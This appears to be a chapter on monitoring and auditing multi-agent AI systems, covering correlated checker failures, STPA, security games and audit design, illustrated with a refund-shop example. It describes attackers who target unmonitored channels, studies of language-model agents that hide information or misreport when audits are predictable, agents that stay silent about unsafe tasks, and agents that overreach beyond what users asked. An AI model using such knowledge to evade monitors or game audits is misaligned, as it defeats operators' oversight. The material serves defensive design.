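Separating parts limits what a compromised part can do, and duplicating a part means another can catch its mistakes. If two checks each miss 1 false date in 10 and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1 in 100, and three such checks will all miss only 1 in 1,000.

Car makers can use this effect to meet a high integrity level with parts built to lower levels. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, has four levels, from A (the least strict) to D. If two parts can each prevent a level D hazard alone, developers may build both to level B, or one to C and the other to A. They must first show that the parts are sufficiently independent, meaning that a fault in one can't spread to the other and that no shared cause is likely to disable both. Running two copies of the same program doesn't normally qualify, because both copies contain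 the same design faults.

When several parts fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Shared causes can account for most joint failures even when they cause only a small fraction of each part's failures. Suppose two pumps each fail 1 time in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, they fail together at least 1 time in 1,000.

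The earlier fault tree for the refund system assumed that the database agent is wrong on 5% of invalid claims and that the policy agent's check misses a tenth of those errors. But both agents run on the same model. Suppose that both misread the date format on international parcels, and that because of such shared mistakes the policy agent misses half of the database agent's errors. The total risk is then

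0.001 + 0.002 + (0.05 × 0.5) = 0.028

instead of 0.008. The system makes 28 wrong refunds for every 1,000 invalid claims instead of 8, although the database agent makes no more errors than before.

The operator could easily overlook this when testing the policy agent on a general set of false dates, where it might still miss only a tenth. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that the miss rate must be measured on errors the checked model actually makes, because a checker can be excellent at catching other errors and still share that model's blind spots. For the refund system, the operator should collect real mistakes by the database agent and count how many the policy agent catches.

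Adding checks that share a blind spot reduces risk only slightly. Suppose the policy agent misses 44% of the database agent's errors because of a blind spot, and a tenth of the rest, which gives the overall miss rate of about half. Adding another agent with the same blind spot reduces the total risk only from 0.028 to about 0.025, and further copies hardly reduce it. Adding an unrelated check that misses a tenth of errors would instead reduce it to about 0.0055.

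Duplication also creates disagreements. If both checks must approve a refund and each wrongly rejects 5% of good claims, together they reject nearly 10%. The operator needs a safe response when the checks disagree. Engineers had one in two early systems that each ran two separately written programs. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap control disconnected if the programs disagreed for too long, and the crew could continue safely without it. In a Swedish railway system, the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. A refund system could hold the payment and ask a person.

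### Programs that fail together

In the 1980s, many engineers hoped to get independent failures by having separate teams write the same program and combining the programs' outputs by vote, a method called N-version programming. Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

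Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, given their individual failure rates. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

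About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Programs from both universities failed together, so a shared teacher cannot explain the result. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so people working separately make the same mistakes there.

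The experiment covered one small problem, and its programmers were students. Proponents of N-version programming criticised it. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only whether failures are statistically independent. They concluded that a calculation which assumes independence can greatly overstate how well voting works, not that voting is useless.

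Operators can't easily settle the question by testing their own systems either, because confirming a very low failure rate takes too many tests. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high reliability.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The study used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many programs had the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.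 Changing the programming language or the agent often made no difference, and some programs from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still helped on average, reducing the mean number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very poor program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and groups of three could usually outvote it. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs because at least two of their members shared the same fault. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, so an operator who could identify one of those would not have needed a vote.

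### How alike language models fail

Larger comparisons of language models show the same pattern. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems. They measured the reliability gain from voting as a share of the gain expected if the models failed independently.

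| Versions in the vote | All combinations | All versions from one model | All versions from one type of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 43% | 27% | 41% |
| Five | 44% | 24% | 42% |

With five versions, average reliability rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. Using different models helped, but changing the prompts hardly made a difference. An operator who makes a second checker by giving the same model a new role and instructions should therefore expect it to have little independence from the first. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values, where a second opinion would be most useful. The researchers left out problems that were very easy or very hard for the models, so the exact percentages may not apply to other work.

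More accurate models don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Upgrading both the database agent and the policy agent could therefore reduce their errors while making the remaining errors harder for either agent to catch.

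*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, where 1 means they rose and fell together exactly. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some of this correlation would occur among any forecasters, because a surprising event makes most of them wrong at once.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) most closely matches the operator's choice of a checker. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But that combination was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap model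 from another company did no better than Opus 4.6.

Song's result has other weaknesses. The study has one author, and some records from the same-model reviews are incomplete. It used planted errors, so it doesn't measure how often a reviewer misses the mistakes that Claude makes naturally. Even the better pair missed more than 40% of the errors, so using a different model as the reviewer is only a modest improvement.

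A check based on different evidence is likely to help more. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and found that in 72% of them, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. A language model did the annotation. Because the sample contained only failures, these figures don't show how often such a check would raise false alarms. But they suggest that an independent checker should look for unused evidence instead of rereading another agent's conclusion. In the refund system, code that reads the courier's date directly would avoid the misreading the two agents shared, but it would still fail if the courier's record were wrong.

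### Accidents in which no part fails

Leveson objects more broadly to ranking parts. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that many accidents in complex systems arise from interactions between parts that each work as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, unfolding the landing legs produced a brief sensor signal that the software mistook for touchdown, so it shut down the engines while the lander was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers had overlooked how one would affect the other.

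The same can happen with refunds. Suppose a customer exchanges headphones on day 25. The database agent correctly reports the latest delivery date, which is now the replacement's. The policy agent correctly reports that refunds end 30 days after delivery, and the date matches the courier's data. The supervisor therefore approves a refund 50 days after the original purchase, and a customer can extend the refund period indefinitely by repeatedly exchanging the headphones. The shop never meant to allow this, but no part has failed, so a fault tree built only from failures of parts would not include it. Duplicating the agents would not help either, because every copy would give the same correct report.

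Wang and colleagues found a comparable interaction in real software. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, the model supplier's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The filter and the surrounding software may each have worked as designed. This finding came from a text search, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Human annotators had blamed agents other than the orchestrator for most of these runs, so looking for a faulty agent can miss the cause.

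Leveson's hazard analysis, STPA, starts from control instead of failure. An analyst of the refund system would take the instruction "pay this refund" and ask when giving it would cause a loss, such as after the refund period for the original purchase has ended. The analyst then asks why the supervisor might give the instruction anyway, and traces the information it relies on back to the delivery date of the replacement. The remedy is to add one line to the rules stating that an exchange doesn't restart the refund period.

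People have begun to apply the method to AI. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends it, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to a published plan for controlling an AI model that might work against its developer. Mylius concluded that the method can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. This suggests that it can produce useful findings for AI systems, but doesn't show that operators who use it have fewer accidents.

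STPA can also be impractical for agents. Its control diagram is easy to draw when a supervisor instructs a transaction agent, but in a mesh, any message might lead the agent that reads it to act. Every channel may therefore carry control, and the analysis can become too large to finish. The zones and fixed message formats described above would make the analysis much easier by limiting which parts can give instructions and what those instructions can contain.

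The main reply to Leveson is that an operator can't work out how much to spend on a hazard just by finding it. An STPA analyst links each unsafe instruction to a loss, so the operator can prioritize the worst losses. But STPA leaves out probabilities by design, and the operator can't use it to determine whether the next $10,000 should go to the supervisor or the database agent. An analyst can also add the exchange problem to a fault tree once someone has noticed it, so Leveson's objection applies more to how people find the tree's entries than to the calculation.

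The two methods therefore work best in sequence. The operator can first use STPA to find dangerous interactions and fix those that need only a clearer rule or a narrower permission. The operator can then put the remaining hazards into the fault tree, compare them, and decide which ones justify continuous monitoring.

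## Dividing a monitoring budget, with and without an attacker who knows the division

After the operator removes unneeded permissions and fixes the dangerous interactions, some risks remain that only monitoring can reduce. The operator has to divide limited detector calls and staff time among them. The best division depends on whether the source of a risk reacts to how the effort is divided. A database agent that misreads dates will misread them at the same rate wherever the operator looks, but an attacker who learns that nobody checks a channel can switch to it.

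### Failures that do not react

When failures occur at a steady rate, the expected loss is a sum over the parts:

loss = sum of (chance of compromise × harm × share the monitor misses)

Monitoring a part lowers only the last factor. The operator should give each additional unit of effort to the part where it reduces loss the most. That part may be neither the most likely to fail nor the one that can do the most harm.

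The table applies this rule to three parts of the refund system, with invented figures for one month. Every 1,000 detector calls run on a part are assumed to halve the share of its failures that go undetected.

| Part | Chance of compromise | Harm | Loss without monitoring | Removed by first 1,000 calls | By second 1,000 | By third 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database agent's reports | 30% | $4,000 | $1,200 | $600 | $300 | $150 |
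| Supervisor's instructions | 2% | $30,000 | $600 | $300 | $150 | $75 |
| Shared case notes | 10% | $1,000 | $100 | $50 | $25 | $12.50 |

With 5,000 calls, the operator should spend 3,000 on the database agent's reports, 2,000 on the supervisor's instructions and none on the case notes. This cuts the total loss from $1,900 to $400. Spending all 5,000 on the database agent, the largest source of loss, would leave a loss of almost $740.

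Each added check tends to bring less benefit because the first checks catch the obvious failures and later ones mostly cover the same failures again. The benefit can shrink quickly. When Li and colleagues placed a detector on the channels MESA ranked highest, expanding coverage from a fifth of the channels to two fifths nearly doubled the detector calls, from 3,105 to 6,008, but raised the share of attacks prevented only from 32.2% to 33.1%. Accuracy on ordinary claims fell from 93.3% to 92.0% because the detector wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless messages. With random placement, the same increase in coverage raised prevention from 14.0% to 21.6%, because a random choice leaves more of the important channels for later. The margins of error are wide enough that the true gains could be somewhat larger or smaller.

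An operator with no fixed budget should stop adding calls when the next 1,000 would cost more than the loss they would remove, including the cost of the good claims they would block. The step-by-step rule can go wrong when effort removes no loss until a whole project is finished. For example, the operator can't compare the order record with the courier's data until it has connected both sources. In such cases, the operator has to compare the cost of the whole project with the loss it would remove.

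### When the weakest part decides

The sum assumes that each part adds its own loss, but sometimes only the weakest part matters. Suppose an attacker can reach the payment credential through an old backup, a log file or a maintenance account. The operator would catch 50% of attempts through the backup, 70% through the log file and 90% through the maintenance account. An attacker who knows these rates will use the backup. Better monitoring of the log file has no value until the operator would also catch at least 70% of attempts through the backup.

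If each day's work raises the catch rate on one route by 10 percentage points, the operator should spend the first two days on the backup, bringing it to 70%. From there, each further 10 points of protection takes two days, because the backup and the log file have to improve together. Once both reach 90%, the next 10 points would take three days, one on each route. The number of days rises even though no single monitor has become harder to improve.

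### The same two channels, twice

The next example has two channels and one perfect monitor that can cover only one channel at a time. Corrupting channel A, which carries the supervisor's payment instructions, costs the shop $10,000. Corrupting channel B, which carries the database agent's reports, costs it $4,000.

First suppose that attacks don't depend on which part is monitored, and that the daily chance of an attack is 0.02 on A and 0.2 on B. Without monitoring, the expected daily loss is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 on A and 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 on B. The operator should always watch B, which leaves only the expected daily loss of 0.2 on A.

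Now suppose an attacker sees the operator's policy and picks the more profitable channel. If the operator always watches B, the attacker corrupts A and the shop loses 10. Always watching A limits the loss to 4. The operator can do better by choosing at random each time. If *q* is the chance of watching A, an attack on A costs the shop 10(1 − *q*) on average and an attack on B costs 4*q*. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

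10(1 − *q*) = 4*q*, so *q* = 5/7

The operator watches channel A five-sevenths of the time and channel B the other two-sevenths, so the attacker can cause an average loss of only about 2.9 on either one.

| Policy | Daily loss if attacks ignore the monitor | Loss per attack if the attacker knows the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Always watch B | 0.2 | 10 |
| Always watch A | 0.8 | 4 |
| Watch each half the time | 0.5 | 5 |
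| Watch A 5/7 of the time, B 2/7 | 0.63 | 2.9 |

The best policy against steady failures is the worst one against an informed attacker, so an operator who faces both has to judge how often the attacker strikes. With these figures, always watching B is better than any other mixture if the attacker strikes on fewer than 6% of days, and the 5/7 mixture is best if the attacker strikes more often.

The attacker may know the odds but must not learn the result of each draw. An attacker who could see which channel the monitor was covering would always corrupt the other one, and the shop would lose 5.7 on average, more than if the operator watched A all the time. Software should therefore make a fresh draw for each message or claim and keep the result secret. Secrecy may be difficult if checked messages take noticeably longer to arrive.

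Some channels need no monitoring. If a third channel could lose only 2, an attacker would ignore it, since attacking either of the others yields 2.9.

Randomising also requires a good monitor. If the monitor catches a share *d* of attacks on the channel it watches, always watching A leaves a loss of 10(1 − *d*) there. Until *d* exceeds 0.6, A remains the attacker's better target, so the operator should always keep the monitor on A. The detector in the MESA tests prevented only 34% of attacks when it covered every channel. With a detector that weak, the operator would do better to improve it, or to limit what a payment instruction can do, than to randomise which channel it watches.

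### Security games and airport patrols

The second version of the example is a small Stackelberg security game, in which a defender commits to a policy for dividing limited protection among several targets. An attacker sees the policy, but not the outcome of each random draw, and chooses one target. Each target has four payoffs: one each for the defender and the attacker if the target is protected when attacked, and one each if it is not.

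The two sides should have separate payoffs because an attacker may not value what the operator values. Suppose the shop still loses 10 from a corrupted payment instruction but the attacker gains only 2, while a false database report loses the shop 4 and gains the attacker 4. If the operator watches A slightly more than a third of the time, the attacker does better by choosing B, and the shop's loss falls to about 1.3. But if the operator has misjudged the attacker, and the attacker gains as much as the shop loses, the attacker will choose A and the loss will be almost 6.7. Watching A 5/7 of the time is safer when the operator doesn't know what the attacker wants, because it limits the loss to 2.9 whichever channel the attacker picks.

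Security agencies have used these games to schedule patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, US federal air marshals on flights, and US Coast Guard patrols. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo et al., 2026) cites estimates that this saved the US government more than $100 million, and proposes using the same approach to oversee AI.

Kim and colleagues propose using these games in three ways. Auditors would choose which training data to recheck for tampering. Evaluators would divide human and AI reviewers among fields such as coding, where errors are common but often do little harm, and medicine, where they may be rarer but more harmful. Companies would decide which model should handle which task. Kim and colleagues accept that an attacker will rarely see the whole policy, but argue that a policy robust to a partial leak is likely to be robust in milder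 conditions too.

The paper is a research agenda and reports no tests. An airport has a fairly fixed list of terminals and checkpoints, but the ways a language model can fail are open-ended and change as people update the model. Kim and colleagues list the payoffs as an unsolved problem, because nobody knows how much harm each failure would do or how often each model fails.

The usual model also assumes that the payoff depends only on which target the attacker chose and whether the defender protected it. This fits a multi-agent system poorly, because the value of guarding one channel depends on how the others are guarded. For example, a false database report does less harm if a monitor later checks the supervisor's decision. An operator can still use the game to divide a monitor's time between a few channels, but should first measure the loss from an attack on each one in a test copy of the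 system, with the other protections switched on.

### Attackers who know where the monitors are

Li and colleagues tested their channel ranking against two adaptive attackers. The operator protected two channels and each attacker corrupted three. The partly informed attacker knew how MESA ranked the channels and attacked the top three. The fully informed attacker also knew which two channels the operator had protected and attacked the three ranked just below them.

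Protecting the top two channels worked well against the partly informed attacker, who wasted two of the three attacks on protected channels. Against the fully informed attacker, it failed in one topology, where 97% of attacks succeeded. In the mesh and in the hierarchy with extra channels, the success rates were only about 7% and 14%, respectively, because agents there could draw on other sources.

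Li and colleagues then had the operator choose the two protected channels at random before each run. The attacker knew how the channels were chosen but not which ones. The researchers ran this test on the chain, the ring and the hub with two models, and the table gives average attack success rates.

| Which two channels the operator protects | Partly informed attacker | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
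| Always the top two | 9.2% | 58.3% |
| Two from all channels | 14.7% | 55.0% |
| Two from the top three | 11.4% | 58.1% |
| Two from the top four | 12.8% | 47.8% |
| The top one, and a second drawn from the top three | 12.8% | 59.4% |
| The top one, and a second drawn from the top four | 10.0% | 55.3% |

Drawing from the top four gave the best result against the fully informed attacker but lost 3.6 percentage points against the partly informed one. On these figures, it beats fixed protection if more than about a quarter of attackers are fully informed.

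The advantage is less certain than it looks in the table. Each figure averages six combinations of topology and model, with three random draws for the randomised policies. A chain of five agents has only four channels, so drawing from the top four is the same as drawing from all of them. The difference between those two policies (47.8% against 55.0%) must therefore come from the ring and the hub, or from chance.

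Nearly half of the fully informed attacks succeeded even against the best policy. An operator who protects two channels against an attacker who corrupts three always leaves at least one attack unopposed. Randomising helped more in the two-channel example because the attacker had only one attempt. When an attacker can corrupt several channels at once, the operator should put more of the budget into narrower permissions and independent checks.

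*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that, above a certain level of attacker capability, a defender should spend nothing on detection and everything on prevention. The proof assumes that detection diverts capable attackers towards rarer but larger losses. If detection doesn't have that effect, the theorem doesn't justify switching off the monitors. An operator also needs some detection to find errors that no attacker caused.

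### Audits that the operator commits to

Monitoring is meant to stop bad work, while auditing involves checking a sample of work and penalising any misconduct found. In theory, a few audits can deter far more misconduct than they catch. In Gary Becker's 1968 economic model of crime, an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) applies this idea to people who may lie to get a benefit. In a refund version of one of its examples, a customer can get $100 for a timely claim or a $50 credit for a late one. The shop charges $200 to anyone it catches lying about the date. If it audits a share *p* of the $100 claims, a customer with a late claim gets 100 − 200*p* dollars on average by lying and 50 by telling the truth, so honesty pays better once *p* exceeds a quarter.

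At exactly a quarter, customers have no reason to prefer lying or honesty, so the shop should audit slightly more than that. If it doubles the penalty to $400, it can halve the audits to just over an eighth and deter lying equally well. Das and colleagues prove more generally that a heavier penalty or a cheaper audit can only help an auditor who commits in advance to the best policy.

A fixed number of audits is riskier than a fixed share. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 claims, half of them timely, and can run 200 audits. If everyone is honest, 500 claims are for $100 and the shop audits 40% of them, which makes lying unprofitable. If everyone claims $100, the same 200 audits cover only 20% of the claims, and lying becomes profitable. Either situation, once established, sustains itself. Das and colleagues show that when the budget is at or below a threshold, here 250 audits, universal lying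 can persist under any audit policy the budget allows.

This could matter a great deal for AI agents that run on the same model, since a change in the model could make many of them misreport at once. An operator who had set the audit budget from a month with little misreporting would then have too few audits. The operator should keep extra audits in reserve, or slow the work down so that the share checked doesn't fall.

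### When a heavier penalty reduces auditing

The result changes if the auditor is also free to react. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, describe a game between a solver, which does the work, and an auditor, which decides whether to check it. The solver gains something from cutting corners and loses reward if the auditor catches it. The auditor earns a reward for catching bad work, but pays for every audit and for every false alarm. Neither has a reason to change its behaviour when

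share of good work = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

share audited = gain from cutting corners / reward lost when caught

The solver's penalty appears only in the second equation. Suppose the auditor gains 8 from a catch, loses 2 on each audit, and loses another 2 on each false alarm. The share of good work is then (8 − 2) / (8 + 2) = 60%. If the solver gains 2 from cutting corners and loses 10 when caught, the auditor checks 20% of the work. Raising the solver's loss to 20 reduces the share audited to 10%, but the share of good work stays at 60%.

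This happens because the auditor checks only as much as its own rewards justify. A heavier penalty makes the solver behave better at first, so audits find less and the auditor checks less often, until cutting corners is worthwhile again. In this model, the operator can improve the solver's conduct only by changing the auditor's rewards. Raising the reward for catching the solver from 8 to 18 would increase the share of good work to 80%.

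An operator can avoid the problem by committing to an audit rate, as the shop does in Das and colleagues' model. If ordinary code selects 20% of the work for checking regardless of recent results, a solver that loses 20 when caught faces an expected penalty of 4 for a gain of 2, so good work is always the better choice. The danger is greatest where a manager, or an auditing agent with a cost target, can reduce the checks after a run of clean results.

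Real agents may never reach the equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it is generally not stable, so the behaviour of two learning agents could keep moving around it. They therefore trained a solver and an auditor together while a third program kept adjusting both agents' rewards. The solver, based on a 7-billion-parameter coding model, could write a program or decline, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose a bug.

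During training, the share of tasks on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. With fixed rewards, or with the solver trained alone, it ended at about 60%. On 400 tasks from another coding benchmark, the share was 56.8%, compared with 84.0% under a simple fixed reward, but the solver also declined so often that it solved fewer tasks overall. The results support adjusting rewards during training, but Agarwal and colleagues made only one training run for each method and did not test whether a heavier penalty alone reduces auditing.

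### Equal audit budgets with very different results

The placement of audits can matter as much as their number. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident found no agent that tried to alert a person. In *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) simulated teams that had learned to stay silent in this way and tested whether audits could train them to report.

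Each team had 64 agents and 128 tasks. Several agents witnessed each task, and any one of them could stop it by reporting it. The whole team earned a reward for every completed task, safe or unsafe, so when one agent reported a task, every agent lost the reward for it. An auditor checked agents at random and fined those who had stayed silent about unsafe work.

A team that learns in small steps may stay silent about an unsafe task even when the fines for silence exceed the reward for completing it. Suppose four agents share one policy and see the same unsafe task. Completing it earns the team 1, and the fines for silence total 1.5 on average, so the team would do better if everyone reported. Now let each agent's chance of staying silent fall from 100% to 99%. Any one report stops the task, so the chance of completing it falls to about 96%. The team loses about 0.04 in reward and saves only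 0.015 in fines, so training pushes it back towards silence.

The auditor can get around this by concentrating the audits. If one group of agents faces fines larger than anything it could gain by staying silent, it learns to report regardless of what the others do. Its reports stop the tasks it witnesses. The other agents then have less to gain from silence, so smaller fines are enough for the next group. Casheekar and Tangirala turned this into a condition that an auditor can check before choosing whom to audit. They then compared five ways of spending the same budget, with 192 training runs for each. A run counted as recovered if the team completed fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of safe ones.

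| How the auditor placed the audits | Meets the condition | Unsafe tasks completed | Runs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from the condition | Yes | 57.41% | 22 |
| To deter any coalition from staying silent | No | 99.62% | 0 |
| The same, with ties settled by the condition | Yes | 58.02% | 26 |
| The same, with ties settled by spreading audits evenly | No | 99.98% | 0 |
| Equally across all agents | No | 99.98% | 0 |

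Auditing everyone equally had almost no effect here, because no group faced enough fines to start reporting. In a related experiment, the better allocation left at least 40 of the 64 agents without any audits.

A larger budget can make up for poor placement. With four times the budget, the allocation built from the condition and the one aimed at coalitions gave almost the same average result, so placement matters most when audits are scarce. How the agents make their choices also matters. In a separate test, a fully shared policy recovered in none of 48 runs when its agents decided independently, and in all 48 when one random draw decided for all of them. The shared draw also changed how the program explored and learned, so the cause of the recovery is uncertain.

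The agents were small neural networks playing a single-step game, and the auditor could always tell whether an agent had stayed silent about unsafe work. Even the best audit placements left more than half of the unsafe tasks running. An operator shouldn't copy the percentages, but the experiment is a good reason to try several placements in a test copy of the system before spreading audits evenly.

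### Whether language models respond to penalties

Most of these models assume an offender who weighs gains against penalties. That may describe a customer who lies about a delivery date, but it is less clear what counts as a penalty for a language model. During training, a penalty can be a lower reward, which changes the model's later behaviour. After training, a penalty has no effect unless the agent's instructions mention it or the agent loses a permission because of it. A shop that rents its model usually can't penalise it through training.

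Where penalties do enter training, their frequency seems to matter as well as their size. In the simplest version of Becker's model, a 2% chance of a fine of 50 deters as well as a certain fine of 1. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) kept the expected fine at 1 and varied the audit rate. The trained model won 3.9 percentage points more of its comparisons before a judge for each tenfold increase in that rate. With rare, severe audits it won 67.2%, barely more than the 66.6% it won with no audits. This is probably because a model can learn only from penalties that occur during training, and rare ones hardly appear in the data. The operator therefore can't save money by raising the fine and cutting the audits, as the shop could with rational customers.

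The same paper found that random audits kept to their budget, but targeted audits, which are triggered when two scoring methods disagree, exceeded theirs. The two methods disagreed more often as the model changed, so the auditor checked 8.2% of the outputs instead of the planned 5%.

Agents that only read about the audit rule respond to it unevenly. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models choose between truthful and misleading reports. When the prompt gave the expected payoff of each choice, the models nearly always took the one with the highest payoff. They mostly hid information when the chance of an audit rose with what they reported, and mostly told the truth otherwise. When they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often, even when it had the highest payoff. An operator who relies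 on deterrence should therefore spell out the consequences for the agent. In the paper's simulations, making 10% of the auditing independent of the report made truth the best choice in 98.4% of cases.

Models also exploit weak rules less skilfully than theory predicts. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) simulated a marketplace that forgives a small number of complaints. The best strategy for a dishonest seller was to lie a little, but a language model told to do this made false claims 47% to 77% of the time. Penalising every excess complaint contained the harm better than acting only after complaints crossed a threshold, because the threshold rule let the model keep making sales between alarms. A security game that assumes a perfectly calculating opponent may therefore prepare defenders for small, careful cheating when the real agent cheats clumsily and often.

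In other experiments, penalties had little effect or the opposite of the intended one. In a game where four players contribute to a common fund, letting people punish each other raised their final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that the same option slightly lowered the contributions of language-model agents, at every model size tested. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models that incurred low penalties in English often incurred higher ones in Vietnamese, and vice versa. Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, apparently misread the scale in one Vietnamese version and maximised its penalties instead of minimising them.

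These results are too mixed for an operator to assume that an announced penalty will deter an agent. The operator can test this by giving the agent the same claims with different stated audit rates and checking whether its error rate changes. If it doesn't, audits help only by finding errors that then get corrected, and the operator can compare them with other monitoring by how much each reduces losses. The operator can still count on penalties to deter customers and staff to some extent, because they have something to lose.

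## Choosing what people review

In most monitoring budgets, staff time runs out first. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) timed volunteers as they decided whether to approve an agent's actions. The median decision took 38.6 seconds when the screen showed a full log of the agent's earlier steps. At that pace, checking 10,000 actions a day would take about 107 hours, or more than 13 people working eight-hour days. The operator therefore has to choose which actions people review and leave the rest to software.

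### Four levels of review

People can approve an action before it takes effect, review it soon afterwards, check it only if it falls in a random sample, or leave it in the log unreviewed. The choice depends on how much harm the action could do, whether anyone could undo it in time, and whether a reviewer could tell from the record that it was wrong.

| Level | Suitable actions | In the refund system |
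|---|---|---|
| Approval first | Serious harm that nobody can undo | Refunds above $500, deletion of customer records |
| Review afterwards | Serious harm that staff can undo if they notice soon | New refund rules that take effect the next day |
| Sampling | Small harm each time, but many such actions | Refunds below $500 |
| Log only | Almost no harm | Order look-ups, satisfaction surveys |

Operators can easily forget to check whether a reviewer has enough information to catch a mistake. In the headphones case, a person would see the same false delivery date as the supervisor and approve the refund too. Sending more refunds for approval won't help until the reviewer can also see the courier's date. If the operator can't provide such evidence, a firm limit in code protects the shop better than a person who has to guess.

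The operator can also make some actions easier to undo by delaying them. If the payment provider sends refunds only at night, staff have until the evening to cancel one, so they can review more refunds later instead of approving them in advance.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agents, should decide which actions need approval. They also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. Otherwise, an agent could remove the evidence that the other three levels depend on.

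Anthropic describes a similar division in Claude Code. The agent can read files without a check. It can also edit files in the user's project without one, because the user can undo the edits with version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to an automatic classifier.

Few actions should need approval, because requiring it only postpones a decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and the third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

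The block rate for overreaching actions was 20 percentage points lower in the group with standing rules than in the group that decided every action. Members of the standing-rules group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, people had approved 133 when asked. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why this group approved more. But an operator who marks every doubtful action "ask" will probably get the same result and still leave most decisions to someone in a hurry.

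### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose the agents of a large shop take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are bad. A monitor catches 80% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. People then get about 208 flags a day, 8 for bad actions and about 200 for good ones. Only about one flag in 26 is real because good actions are so much more common than bad ones.

Improving the catch rate would hardly change this. A monitor that caught all 10 bad actions would still produce 200 false alarms, and 5% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% instead would raise that share to 29%.

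A second automatic check on flagged actions can reduce false alarms. Suppose it clears 95% of the false flags but also 10% of the real ones. These figures are close to Anthropic's results for its two-stage classifier. The second stage reduced wrong blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped.

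The operator could also ask people to review only irreversible actions. Suppose there are 500 of these a day, including 4 of the 10 bad actions. The table gives daily averages, with reading time based on 38.6 seconds per item.

| What people review | Items | Bad actions among them | Share that are bad | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 107 hours |
| Every irreversible action | 500 | 4 | 0.8% | 5.4 hours |
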